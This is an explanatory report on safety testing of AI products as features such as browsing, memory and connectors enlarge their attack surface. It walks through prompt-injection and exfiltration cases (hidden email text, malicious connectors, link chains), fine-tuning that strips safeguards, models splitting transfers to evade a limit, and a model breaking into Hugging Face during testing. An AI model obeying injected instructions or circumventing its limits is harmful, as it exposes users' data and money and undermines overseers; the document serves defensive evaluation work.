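# Safety testing before release when a new feature expands an AI product's attack surface

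## Why a tested model can become unsafe when its product gains a feature

Companies that develop AI systems test them for safety before release, checking, for example, whether a system will give instructions for violence, leak private information or follow a stranger's orders. The products keep changing after release. A chatbot that once only exchanged text with its user may later accept photographs, search the web, keep notes about the user or place orders in a shop. Each of these additions is a feature, meaning a change to what the product can take in, remember or do, whether or not the developer retrains the underlying model. A feature usually also enlarges the product's attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can feed something into the system, get something out of it or make it act. The purpose of testing a feature before release is to find out whether the earlier safety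 results still hold with the feature added, and what new dangers it brings.

### The model and the product

A product such as ChatGPT is built around a model, a neural network that has learned its behaviour from large amounts of data. The developer surrounds the model with a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words), filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, tools such as a web browser, and stored data such as files or past conversations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Some of the surrounding parts are safeguards, a term for any protection in or around the model, including safety training, filters and steps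 at which the user must confirm an action.

Every safety test runs on one particular arrangement of these parts, and changing a single part can greatly change the result. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) placed two models in a simulated bank and told them not to transfer more than $1,000 at once or split a larger sum to get round the limit. When asked in plain chat to transfer $2,000, one model declined and cited the limit. Given the same rules and request but a working payment tool, the same model sent $1,000 twice. Across all requests with the tool, Llama 3.1 attempted or completed forbidden transfers in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on the framing of the request, and Mistral 7B did so in 0% to 76%. In chat, Llama 3.1 never gave an answer that broke the rules, and Mistral 7B did so in at most 18% of cases under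 any framing.

This compares what a model says in chat with what it does with a tool, because a model without a payment tool cannot make a forbidden payment. Both models are also old. But a tester who had seen only Llama's chat answers would have had no reason to expect the transfers.

The same gap appears when the user openly asks for something harmful. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) presents 100 harmful tasks in two versions, one for a chatbot and one for an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, attempted 12% of the tasks in chat and 74% when it controlled a web browser. Other researchers have found similar gaps with other kinds of agent. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), building a model into a coding agent raised the rate of successful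 attacks 1.6-fold on average.

A new feature can make a model less safe even if it only lets the model read web pages. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download) received harmful requests, first on their own and then with an instruction to fetch a related web page. The share of answers that scored 3 or more on a five-point scale of harm rose from 28.7% to 47.1%, although nobody had tampered with the pages. Even pages that warned against the behaviour in question raised the average score from 1.80 to 2.25, whereas pages on unrelated subjects did not raise it. The order of the steps, which a product team might regard as an engineering detail, also affected the score. The average across all related pages was 2.44 instead of 2.66 when the model fetched the page in reply to an innocent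 request before it received the harmful one.

It is less clear how far such findings apply to the strongest commercial models. When Nawal and colleagues repeated the comparison with warning pages on closed models, the score rose by less than a tenth of a point for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that ChatGPT agent, which browses and acts for its user, gave fewer unsafe answers than the earlier o3 model in every category of OpenAI's harder test set. However, OpenAI had trained a new model for the product, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the feature. The evidence supports the claim that nobody can predict the size of a feature's effect on refusals from tests run before it was added, but not the broader claim that features always weaken refusals.

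Researchers disagree about how much a test of the model alone is worth. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of models. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts part of their case but holds that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. For a new feature, the two positions lead to much the same practice. If safety training has removed an unwanted behavior from the model, every product built on the model benefits, but the developer still has to check that the benefit remains after the feature is added. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says, an assessment has to cover the configured system and the conditions in which it operates.

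### What a feature changes

The most visible change is a new kind of input. Suppose a chatbot begins to accept images, and a user photographs a restaurant menu to have it translated. Any writing in the picture reaches the model, including writing the user did not notice, and a filter that scans only typed text will miss it.

A feature can also give the model access to new data. An assistant connected to a user's email can find the date of a dentist's appointment, but it can read bank statements and medical letters too. A mistake or an attack that would once have exposed a single conversation may now expose years of correspondence.

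New actions also increase the harm a mistake can do. A user can ignore a shopping assistant's bad advice about which kettle to buy, but once the assistant can pay, it can misunderstand a request and spend money before anyone has checked the purchase.

The least visible change is persistence, which carries information from one session to the next. An assistant with a memory might summarise a newsletter on Monday and store a line that the newsletter's author wrote to favour a certain brand. That line can bias the assistant's advice on Friday, in a new conversation where nobody mentions the newsletter. Testers cannot catch this if they start every conversation with an empty memory.

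Real features often combine several of these changes. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives two reasons why a browser adds so much risk. Every page, advertisement and embedded document is a possible way in for an attacker, and the agent can then follow links, fill in forms and download files on the attacker's behalf.

Besides opening new routes to and from the model, a feature can increase the system's dangerous capabilities. A search tool, for example, can let a model find specialist knowledge that appears in a single obscure publication and that it did not retain from training. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, tested this on ChatGPT agent before its release. It chose ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, against an average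 of 1.5 for o3. On hard virology questions that depended less on searching, it failed where o3 had failed. Ten hand-picked questions are a small sample, and the model was new as well as the tools, but the gain appeared on the questions where search would be expected to help.

Refusal tests do not measure this effect, because they record whether a system declines, not how good its help would be. The effect is also awkward to measure because, as OpenAI points out, a model that can browse may look up the answers to a published test, which inflates its score on any question meant to measure reasoning.

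### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Feature testing involves two kinds of attack that people often confuse. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The user is the attacker, and the victims are usually other people, such as the target of a fraud that the model helps write. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that the model reads, to turn the model against its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares this to social engineering, the kind of deception used in phishing emails.

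Anthropic describes a typical case in which a user asks an agent to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email looks like a vendor enquiry but contains white text on a white background, which the agent can read but the user cannot see. The hidden text is an instruction to forward every message containing the word "confidential" to an outside address and then carry on with the replies. If the attack works, the attacker gets the confidential mail, while the user gets the drafts and notices nothing. Security specialists call this transfer of private data to an attacker "data exfiltration".

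Training the model to refuse harmful requests does little against such an attack, because nobody has made a request that looks harmful. The user wanted help with meetings, and forwarding an email is something the same user might ordinarily ask for. Forwarding it is wrong here because the instruction came from the vendor, but the model receives the user's words and the vendor's words together as material to process. Policies on harmful content don't forbid writing a resignation letter either, but in an internal OpenAI demonstration described in eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, a planted email led an agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when it should have drafted an out-of-office reply.

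A jailbreak is possible wherever someone can talk to a model, but prompt injection in this sense requires a product that brings in other people's content, so the software developer Simon Willison defines it as an attack on applications built on top of models. A feature that fetches web pages or opens attachments can therefore create a problem the original chatbot did not have, even if that chatbot reliably refused harmful requests.

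Some sources use these terms differently. Learn Prompting, a teaching site, counts any input that overrides the developer's instructions as prompt injection, whoever wrote it. One of OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent is called "prompt injection hijacking", although the attack comes from the user. The US standards institute NIST uses "agent hijacking" or "indirect prompt injection" when the instructions arrive in outside data. Readers therefore need to know who the attacker was before they can interpret a test result under one of these names.

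### What a pre-release evaluation consists of

Most evaluations begin with automated test sets, which are fixed collections of prompts whose answers a second model usually grades. They are easy to repeat, so a developer can run the same set before and after adding a feature and compare the results. But a set stops being useful once models pass nearly all of it. OpenAI found that its recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard set of forbidden requests, so it built a harder set from longer conversations.

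Red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker and try to make the system fail, fills part of the gap because, unlike a fixed test set, the attackers can adapt to the product. Bengio and colleagues warn that the outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use, and that failing to find a problem does not show that the risk is low. Programs now do some of this work. For example, OpenAI has trained a model named GPT-Red to attack its other models, and keeps it separate from the ones it releases.

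Developers bring in outside testers because their own staff lack some of the expertise needed and because a company has an interest in finding its product safe. For ChatGPT agent, cybersecurity organisations looked for prompt injections, while SecureBio examined biological risks, partly through about ten hours of red-teaming by two virologists. Government bodies also take part in some tests. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the security company Gray Swan and several AI developers on a study of a public competition in which participants attacked AI agents.

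Someone at the company then has to decide whether to release the product. For the most severe risks, the larger developers follow a frontier safety framework, a published policy for assessing and limiting those risks. The decision requires judgement rather than just adding up test scores. For example, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as if it could and turned on the matching safeguards. A company can also release a product with part of it turned off.

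The public learns about the safety tests and safeguards of a released model or product mainly through its system card, a report in which the developer chooses what to include. Some omissions have a good reason. OpenAI, for example, left out the details of successful injections so as not to guide future attackers, but this also means outsiders cannot check how hard the red team tried.

### Questions to put to any launch

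A reader of a system card or a launch announcement should be able to answer five questions.

- What changed? A full answer covers the inputs, data, actions and memory that the feature adds, and whether the developer retrained the model at the same time.
- What did the testers examine? Refusal of harmful requests, resistance to prompt injection and dangerous capability call for separate tests, and a good score on one says little about the others.
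- In which configuration? Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, notes that evaluators may relax safeguards on purpose, to observe behaviour that the safeguards would suppress. Such a test shows what the model can do, not how well the product holds it back. The configuration can even shift under the testers' hands: midway through SecureBio's work, ChatGPT agent apparently began to answer after one short step of reasoning, and its scores fell.
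- Who did the testing? It matters whether they worked for the developer, how long they had and how much of the system they could reach.
- With what result? A percentage needs its unit, since an attack success rate may count single attempts or whole scenarios with many attempts each. The answer should also include what the developer fixed afterwards, and whether anyone repeated the test on the version that went out.

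## Mapping what the feature exposes

Testers cannot attack an entry point that nobody has noticed, so work on a new feature begins with a written map of what it exposes. Security engineers call this threat modelling, a practice much older than AI agents. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, recommends tracing each path from untrusted content to a harmful action, then finding the independent barrier that limits the damage. To do that, a team needs to list the content the feature lets in, the data it can reach, the actions it allows and the information it stores. The team then checks these lists against the features already live.

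### Drawing up the lists

The list of content the feature reads should name every source and everyone who can write to it. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) sorts an email assistant's tools by who can write the data they return. Tools that fetch contacts or drafts return data that the email program manages, while tools that open messages or attachments may return anything a stranger chose to send.

Tools belong on this list too, because the model reads text that someone wrote in their descriptions and results. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), produced by six security agencies from five countries, warns that a misleading description can make an agent choose tools unreliably, and that agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

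A feature can usually reach far more data than it needs. The agencies mention a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. Passwords and access keys deserve their own entry because they give access to other systems. Data can also leak without an attacker. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of an agent that loads credentials while debugging a program and later includes them in an outgoing email.

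Actions such as sending, paying and deleting are easy to list, but other ways for data to leave the system are easier to miss, because almost any request to a web address can carry data in the address itself. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) includes loading an image among these ways, and even showing a link for the user to click.

Two products that Willison discusses had channels of this kind. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could include images stored on an outside server, and opening the email could pass data to an attacker. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only approved domains, but one of them was Anthropic's own service for developers. The security company PromptArmor showed that an injected instruction could make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account there. A team that lists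 only the buttons and commands in its product will miss such channels, so it also needs to list the network requests.

For each action, the map should also record how far the agent can get before it needs approval from a person or an independent control. OpenAI calls the worst outcome within that limit the "maximum completed effect". Even if a user must approve every outgoing message, the agent may already have read a confidential file and have another way to disclose it.

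The list of stored information covers saved notes, downloaded files and login sessions, and records who can write to each, who can read it and when it expires. A store shared between users is a risk in itself because one user's private data, such as a budget, might appear in an answer to another user. Anything the assistant will read again also belongs on the list of content, since an attacker may have influenced it. Memory needs its own tests for the same reason.

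### Why combinations matter

A feature that is reasonable on its own can be dangerous in combination with another. In November 2025 PromptArmor tested Antigravity, Google's programming tool, with a web page that contained hidden instructions. The project's settings blocked Antigravity's file reader from opening a file of access keys, but the restriction did not apply to the command line. The agent then read the file through the command line and used its browser to send the keys out.

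A system is vulnerable to this kind of data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Because models cannot reliably separate instructions by source, he recommends removing one of the three conditions instead of relying on filters. A filter that stops 95% of attacks would count as a failure in web security, where an attacker can keep trying until one attack succeeds.

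Willison finds that the ability to send data out is the easiest condition to remove in practice, because an assistant without access to private data or outside content is much less useful. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's outgoing network requests. An injected instruction can still distort an answer in this mode, but it has fewer ways to send data to an attacker. OpenAI's security chief said the setting removes some functionality and is meant for people at higher risk.

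The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An injected instruction could also make an agent delete a database, which requires no outward channel at all. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such cases by widening the third condition to include any change the agent can make. Under the rule, an agent may have no more than two of these properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. Meta gives an example of each permitted pair:

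- A travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details. It asks before every booking or payment, and it opens only addresses that come from trusted sources.
- A research assistant reads the web and fills in forms freely. It works in an isolated browser that is not logged in to any of the user's accounts.
- An internal programming agent can read and change a company's live systems. It sees only material from trusted authors.

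An agent that needs all three properties must have a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta also lets an agent switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, it can browse first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to them could change only things of little consequence. Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk". This resolves the objection, but the rule now depends on the team correctly identifying which systems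 are sensitive.

Meta says that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, or against a user who approves a warning without reading it. A controlled study that Anthropic published in August 2026 shows that the second weakness is serious. In the study, 1,053 paid developers used a programming agent that asked for permission as it worked. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic's "auto mode", in which software makes these decisions, would have blocked 89% of the commands. Human approval is therefore weak protection in a product that asks for it constantly, and an automated check may do better.

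There is also evidence that an agent with all three properties can resist attack. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its programming agent, Claude Code, with 72 prompt injection scenarios. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode would stop an agent from running a malicious software package that a project's instructions tell it to install. Even if such results hold up, a team still needs the map to find where the three properties meet, because testers should concentrate their attacks there.

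### A worked example

Suppose an email assistant can read the user's mail and save draft replies, which only the user can send. Its developer adds web browsing, and later memory. The table shows what each addition contributes.

| | Email assistant | Added by browsing | Added by memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, and who can write it | Messages and attachments, from anyone; contacts and drafts, from the user | Web pages, adverts and comments, from anyone | Notes that the assistant makes from anything it has read |
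| Data within reach | Mailbox and contacts | Accounts the browser is logged in to | Facts from earlier conversations |
| Actions and ways out | Saves drafts | Requests pages, fills in forms, downloads files | Changes what the assistant does in later sessions |
| What it stores | Drafts | Downloads and login sessions | Notes that last until someone deletes them |
| Combination to test | A stranger's email alters a reply that the user sends without checking | An email makes the assistant put private text into a web address and open it | A web page plants a note that affects how the assistant handles mail days later |

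The original assistant has only two of Meta's three properties, since it reads private mail and messages from strangers but cannot send anything. Browsing adds the third, even if the developer intended it only for looking things up, because every page request can also send data out. A team that tested browsing in an empty account would miss this because there would be no mail to steal.

Memory adds another difficulty because Meta's rule applies to a single session. If the assistant saves a note from a hostile page and handles private mail in a later session, each session seems to follow the rule, yet the attacker's words are present in both. The team can avoid this by treating every note as untrusted until its source has been checked.

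Memory and web access together caused a data leak in July 2026. Anthropic had designed Claude's page-fetching tool to open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, so that an attacker could not get Claude to put private data into an address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. A researcher, Ayush Paul, built a site that led Claude through a series of links whose order spelled out what it remembered about the user. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

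### How the number of combinations grows

A new feature forms a pair with each feature already in the product, so a team that adds a sixth feature has five new pairs to check, even if the feature itself is small. A product with n features has n(n−1)/2 pairs in total, which is ten pairs for five features and 45 for ten.

Checking features in pairs is not always enough, because the three conditions for data theft may come from three different features. One connector might read web pages, another might open private files and a third might post messages, so no two of them meet all three conditions. Five features form ten groups of three, and ten features form 120.

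Few teams could test all of these thoroughly. Teams can save time by labeling each feature once with whichever of Meta's three properties it has, then giving the most attention to groups that together have all three. The labels will not reveal every problem. In Antigravity, for instance, the command line undid a restriction on another tool. OpenAI similarly warns that a command line with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls. General-purpose tools like these need testing alongside every other feature, whatever their labels.

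### An early test of new functions

In December 2023, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* how much new functions could expose even when the underlying model stayed the same. They attacked three functions that OpenAI had recently offered to developers building on GPT-4: fine-tuning, which let developers train the model further on their own examples; function calling, which let the model operate other software; and knowledge retrieval, which let it search uploaded documents.

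To test fine-tuning, the researchers trained versions of GPT-4 on different sets of examples and gave each version 520 harmful requests. Another copy of GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The original model's answers got the worst grade on 0.8% of the requests, compared with 71.2% after training on 100 questions with harmless answers. OpenAI's filter had rejected the openly harmful training sets, but the 100-question set contained nothing that would trigger it.

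One version of the model, trained on passages from books and then on ordinary instructions, gave the worst kind of answer to only 3.5% of plain requests. When the researchers added the opening words of a harmful answer to each request, the figure rose to 80.8%, although this technique did not work on the original model. A refusal test that used only plain requests would have made this version look almost safe.

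The paper also says in its summary that 15 harmful examples can remove core safeguards, but the experiment behind that number measured only bias about Hillary Clinton. The researchers mixed 15 hostile answers about her with 2,269 harmless examples. The share of negative answers to 20 questions about her rose from 5% to 30%, and with 30 hostile examples it reached 100%. This shows that a little bad data can bias a model on one subject, but not that 15 examples make a model answer dangerous requests in general.

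To test function calling, the researchers built an assistant for an imaginary food delivery service. It revealed the full list of functions it could call, ran them with whatever inputs a user supplied and helped to attack one of them. In the retrieval tests, a user asked for a summary of a document that contained a hidden instruction, and the assistant called a function that transferred money. However, the researchers could not jailbreak GPT-4 with text from functions or documents, because it did not treat that text as having more authority than the user. They recommended repeating that test on later models.

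By the time Pelrine and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had begun to close some of these gaps with a training-data filter that blocked a set of 340 harmful examples another group had used to remove GPT-4's safeguards. But such a filter cannot stop an attack through a retrieved document, and other companies' products had the same weakness. In September 2025, a day after the release of Notion 3.0, a workplace application with AI agents, Abi Raghuram reported an attack that, like the GPT-4 experiment, combined a document with an action the agent could take. When a user asked for a summary of a PDF, hidden text in it led the agent to collect the company's client list and put it into a web search, which passed the list to the attacker.

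### Connectors that arrive after the test

All of this assumes that the team knows which features the product will have. But many products now let users or other companies add connectors, which link an assistant to outside services such as a code repository or a messaging app. Someone can therefore create a new combination of features months after the developer has finished testing. Most connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024.

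A single connector may be dangerous from the start. The one for GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, met all three of Willison's conditions because it could read public comments that anyone can write, open private projects and publish changes.

An approved connector can also change later. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide from the US signals intelligence agency, warns that a trusted connector can often gain new abilities or access to more data without anyone approving the change. It cites a demonstration in which researchers attached a malicious connector to an agent that already had a trustworthy one for WhatsApp. The malicious connector had a harmless description at installation, so a check at that point would have found nothing wrong. After its second use, it switched to a hostile description that led the agent to expose the user's messages.

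The same concern applies to "skills", packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a task. *AgentTrap* (2026) tests whether agents follow, block or miss malicious behaviour in these packages, which it describes as executable workflows that shape what a model believes it should do. A reviewer who reads only the code may therefore miss an attack in the instructions.

Guidance from 2026 largely agrees on how organisations should handle components that change. The six agencies criticise systems that check permissions only at start-up. In their scenario, an attacker takes over a scheduling component in a customer support agent. The agent still relies on its old permissions, which gives the attacker a route to billing and refunds. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the agencies also recommend a register of approved third-party components. The NSA advises organisations to record the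 version of each connector, separate tools for public data from tools for sensitive data, and filter outgoing traffic. OpenAI adds that if a read-only connector gains the ability to make changes, that ability should stay blocked until the person responsible has reviewed it.

These measures suit a company that chooses the connectors its staff may use, but they are harder to apply in a product whose users can add their own. Notion, for example, left the decision to its users, who in Willison's view were unlikely to understand the danger. The maker of such a product cannot test every connector, but it can build a hostile one and attach it beside a trusted one, as the researchers did with WhatsApp. If the hostile connector can get the other's data, the maker has found a weakness that does not depend on which connectors its users later choose.

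## Deciding whether the feature requires a new evaluation

Once a team knows what a feature exposes, it has to decide whether earlier test results still cover the product. Repeating every test after every change would take too long, but relying on old results could leave a new danger unexamined. Several frontier safety frameworks and laws contain rules for this decision, though most of these rules bind only the developers of the most advanced models. Some rules base the need for a new evaluation on what changed in the product, and others on how capable the model has become or how long ago the developer last reported.

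### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. For each, OpenAI has defined a High and a Critical level of capability. OpenAI documents a model's capabilities in a Capabilities Report and the protections against a given risk in a Safeguards Report.

The framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach one of these levels, unless an existing Safeguards Report already covers the risks. One of OpenAI's examples of a deployment that is covered is a change in how people use an existing model, such as "significant new features", if it makes an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI could therefore have to reassess a model it hasn't retrained because of what the product now allows the model to do. But OpenAI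 does not define "significant", and doubtful cases go to its Safety Advisory Group, which consists of the company's own leaders.

OpenAI is now rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced this in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had also found that another model, Astra, might have reached the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that rating in *Path to Astra*.

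OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of this approach. For models subject to EU law, the company commits to updating its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Its examples are further training that changes what the model can do, a new integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident.

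### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms linked to the models' capabilities. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

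That chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* provides for two levels of testing. Under Measure 1.2, developers run lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, at trigger points that they describe and justify in advance. A trigger point may depend on elapsed time, computing power, who has access to the model, or the model's affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. For example, a developer could decide to run a short automated test whenever it adds a new tool. If the results are worrying, the developer tests more widely or carries out a full assessment.

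Measure 7.6 requires a full assessment after release when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. One example in the Code is a material change in the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances, which may result from "access to additional tools". Another is a material change in how other systems integrate the model. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the assessment before putting the changed version on the market. In other cases, such as the discovery of a weakness in an earlier test, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish.

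The stricter deadline therefore depends on what counts as changing a model. The Code treats versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model, so a developer could hardly argue that adding a browser changes only the product. It is less clear whether a feature that adds no tool, such as a new way of storing past conversations, changes the model. If it is only a change in integration, the developer could arguably release it first and update the report later.

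OpenAI's description of its own practice is looser than the Code in two places. Signatories commit to running lighter tests at trigger points, whereas OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" do so. The Code also requires an updated report on a developer's most capable models every six months, unless their capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed. OpenAI's version of this exemption mentions only capabilities, so a model that had gained a browser but no new skill would be exempt under OpenAI's wording but not under the Code's. As a signatory, OpenAI is still committed to the Code.

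The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement starts in 2027 for models that were already on the market when the rules began to apply in August 2025, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

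These powers enforce the Act, since the Code is voluntary. A signatory that released a browser agent without the assessment in Measure 7.6 would lose its simplest way of showing compliance, but the Office would still have to establish that the signatory had broken the Act.

### Rules based on capability or time

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) schedules assessments mainly by the calendar. Under the October 2024 version, a comprehensive assessment was due when a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Anthropic had doubled the time limit from the original three months because the shorter interval made teams prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods.

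Adding a browser doesn't increase effective compute, although it might have counted among the accumulated improvements. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, no longer uses either trigger. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model in public use on a date at most 30 days before publication. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed.

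The timing rules do not mention features or tools. If Anthropic added a browser to an existing model just after the cut-off date for one Risk Report, the browser could be in use for about seven months before the next report covered it. Anthropic could test the browser much earlier, and it publishes separate system cards for new models. The policy also requires Anthropic to keep to the protections described in a Risk Report or disclose noteworthy changes, so a feature that removed one of these protections should eventually be disclosed.

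Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind assesses a frontier model for its first external deployment. It assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Adding a browser could count as a new capability under this wording, but the case is weaker for memory, which may not improve a model's performance on any task.

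California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a model has changed enough to qualify. OpenAI presents its Governance Framework as the document California requires, but the words "substantially modified" do not appear in it, and the part on updating reports covers only models subject to EU law. Readers therefore cannot tell from the framework whether OpenAI would treat a new feature as a substantial modification.

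New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows the California law and also covers substantially modified models, so it leaves much the same question open.

### Three decisions

Suppose a company has tested an advanced chatbot that has no memory and no tools. It plans to make the context window, the amount of text the model can consider at once, five times longer, then add a memory that keeps facts about each user between conversations, and finally let the model operate a web browser. None of these changes involves retraining. The table shows the most likely answer under each rule, assuming it applied to this company.

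| Rule | Longer context window | Memory | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Unclear; depends on whether the existing reports still apply | Usually no, unless a safeguard relied on the lack of memory | Probably yes, though some old results may still apply |
| EU Code, lighter tests | Yes, if the developer chose window length or computing power as a trigger | Yes, if the developer chose stored data as a trigger | Yes, if the developer chose new tools as a trigger |
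| EU Code, full assessment | Unclear; depends on whether the change is material | Unclear; depends mainly on the risk of manipulation | Yes, before release, if the change is material |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | In the next Risk Report | In the next Risk Report | In the next Risk Report, unless the result counts as a much more capable model |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Only if performance rises materially | Probably no | Probably yes |
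| California's SB 53 | Unclear | Probably no | Unclear |

The longer window is easy to overlook because the product looks the same to its users. But a model that can read a whole program at once may find security flaws that it would miss in fragments, and a longer conversation gives an attacker more opportunities. Under OpenAI's rule, either effect could make an existing report inapplicable. Under the Code, the best argument for a full assessment is that longer inputs take more computing power to process. The Code lists increased "inference compute", the computing power a model uses to answer, as a possible cause of material change. Neither text indicates whether a fivefold increase is enough. Developers have sometimes released a much longer window with little public documentation, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, which had no system card.

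Whether adding memory requires a new evaluation depends on what the earlier safety argument assumed. OpenAI accepts several kinds of argument that a model will not cause severe harm on its own initiative, including that it cannot because it lacks output channels or "mechanisms to persist". If the Safeguards Report relied on this argument, one of its premises no longer holds once the model has memory, and OpenAI's rule calls for a new assessment. If the report relied on refusals and monitoring, it may still apply, although a monitor that examines one conversation at a time could miss a harmful request spread over several days.

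The rules also differ on which harms count. The European Commission's Code includes harmful manipulation, including through "personalised targeting", among the four risks that every signatory must assess. A memory feature could make such targeting easier by storing facts about the user. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, and its Governance Framework suggests that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release. The same feature could therefore require a new manipulation assessment under the Code but not under OpenAI's framework.

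The browser agent is the clearest case because the Code lists additional tools as a cause of material change. But it may not need a completely new set of tests. OpenAI tries to measure the most that an attacker could get out of a model, so it tests models at their strongest settings and with the best supporting software available. If the original tests included web access, their results on dangerous capabilities may still hold, but they would not show whether the chatbot's safeguards work when the harmful material comes from a web page or when the model acts instead of answering. The developer could keep the capability results and retest the safeguards.

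Anthropic's policy is harder to apply to the browser because it compares the capabilities of models, and the browser is a change to the product. The policy does not specify whether a model with a browser counts as more capable than the same model without one. If the browser does not count as added capability, a browser agent and a longer context window have the same effect on the reporting schedule, even though the browser agent can act on other people's websites.

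### Harm too small for the rules

All these frameworks address very large harms, so the leak of a Claude user's personal details in July 2026 would fall far below their thresholds. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its Governance Framework includes smaller disasters, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's examples of catastrophic risk are existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.

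Ordinary theft falls far short of these figures. If attackers used a browser agent to steal $1,000 from each victim, a single incident would need a million victims to cause $1 billion in losses, and 100 million to cause $100 billion.

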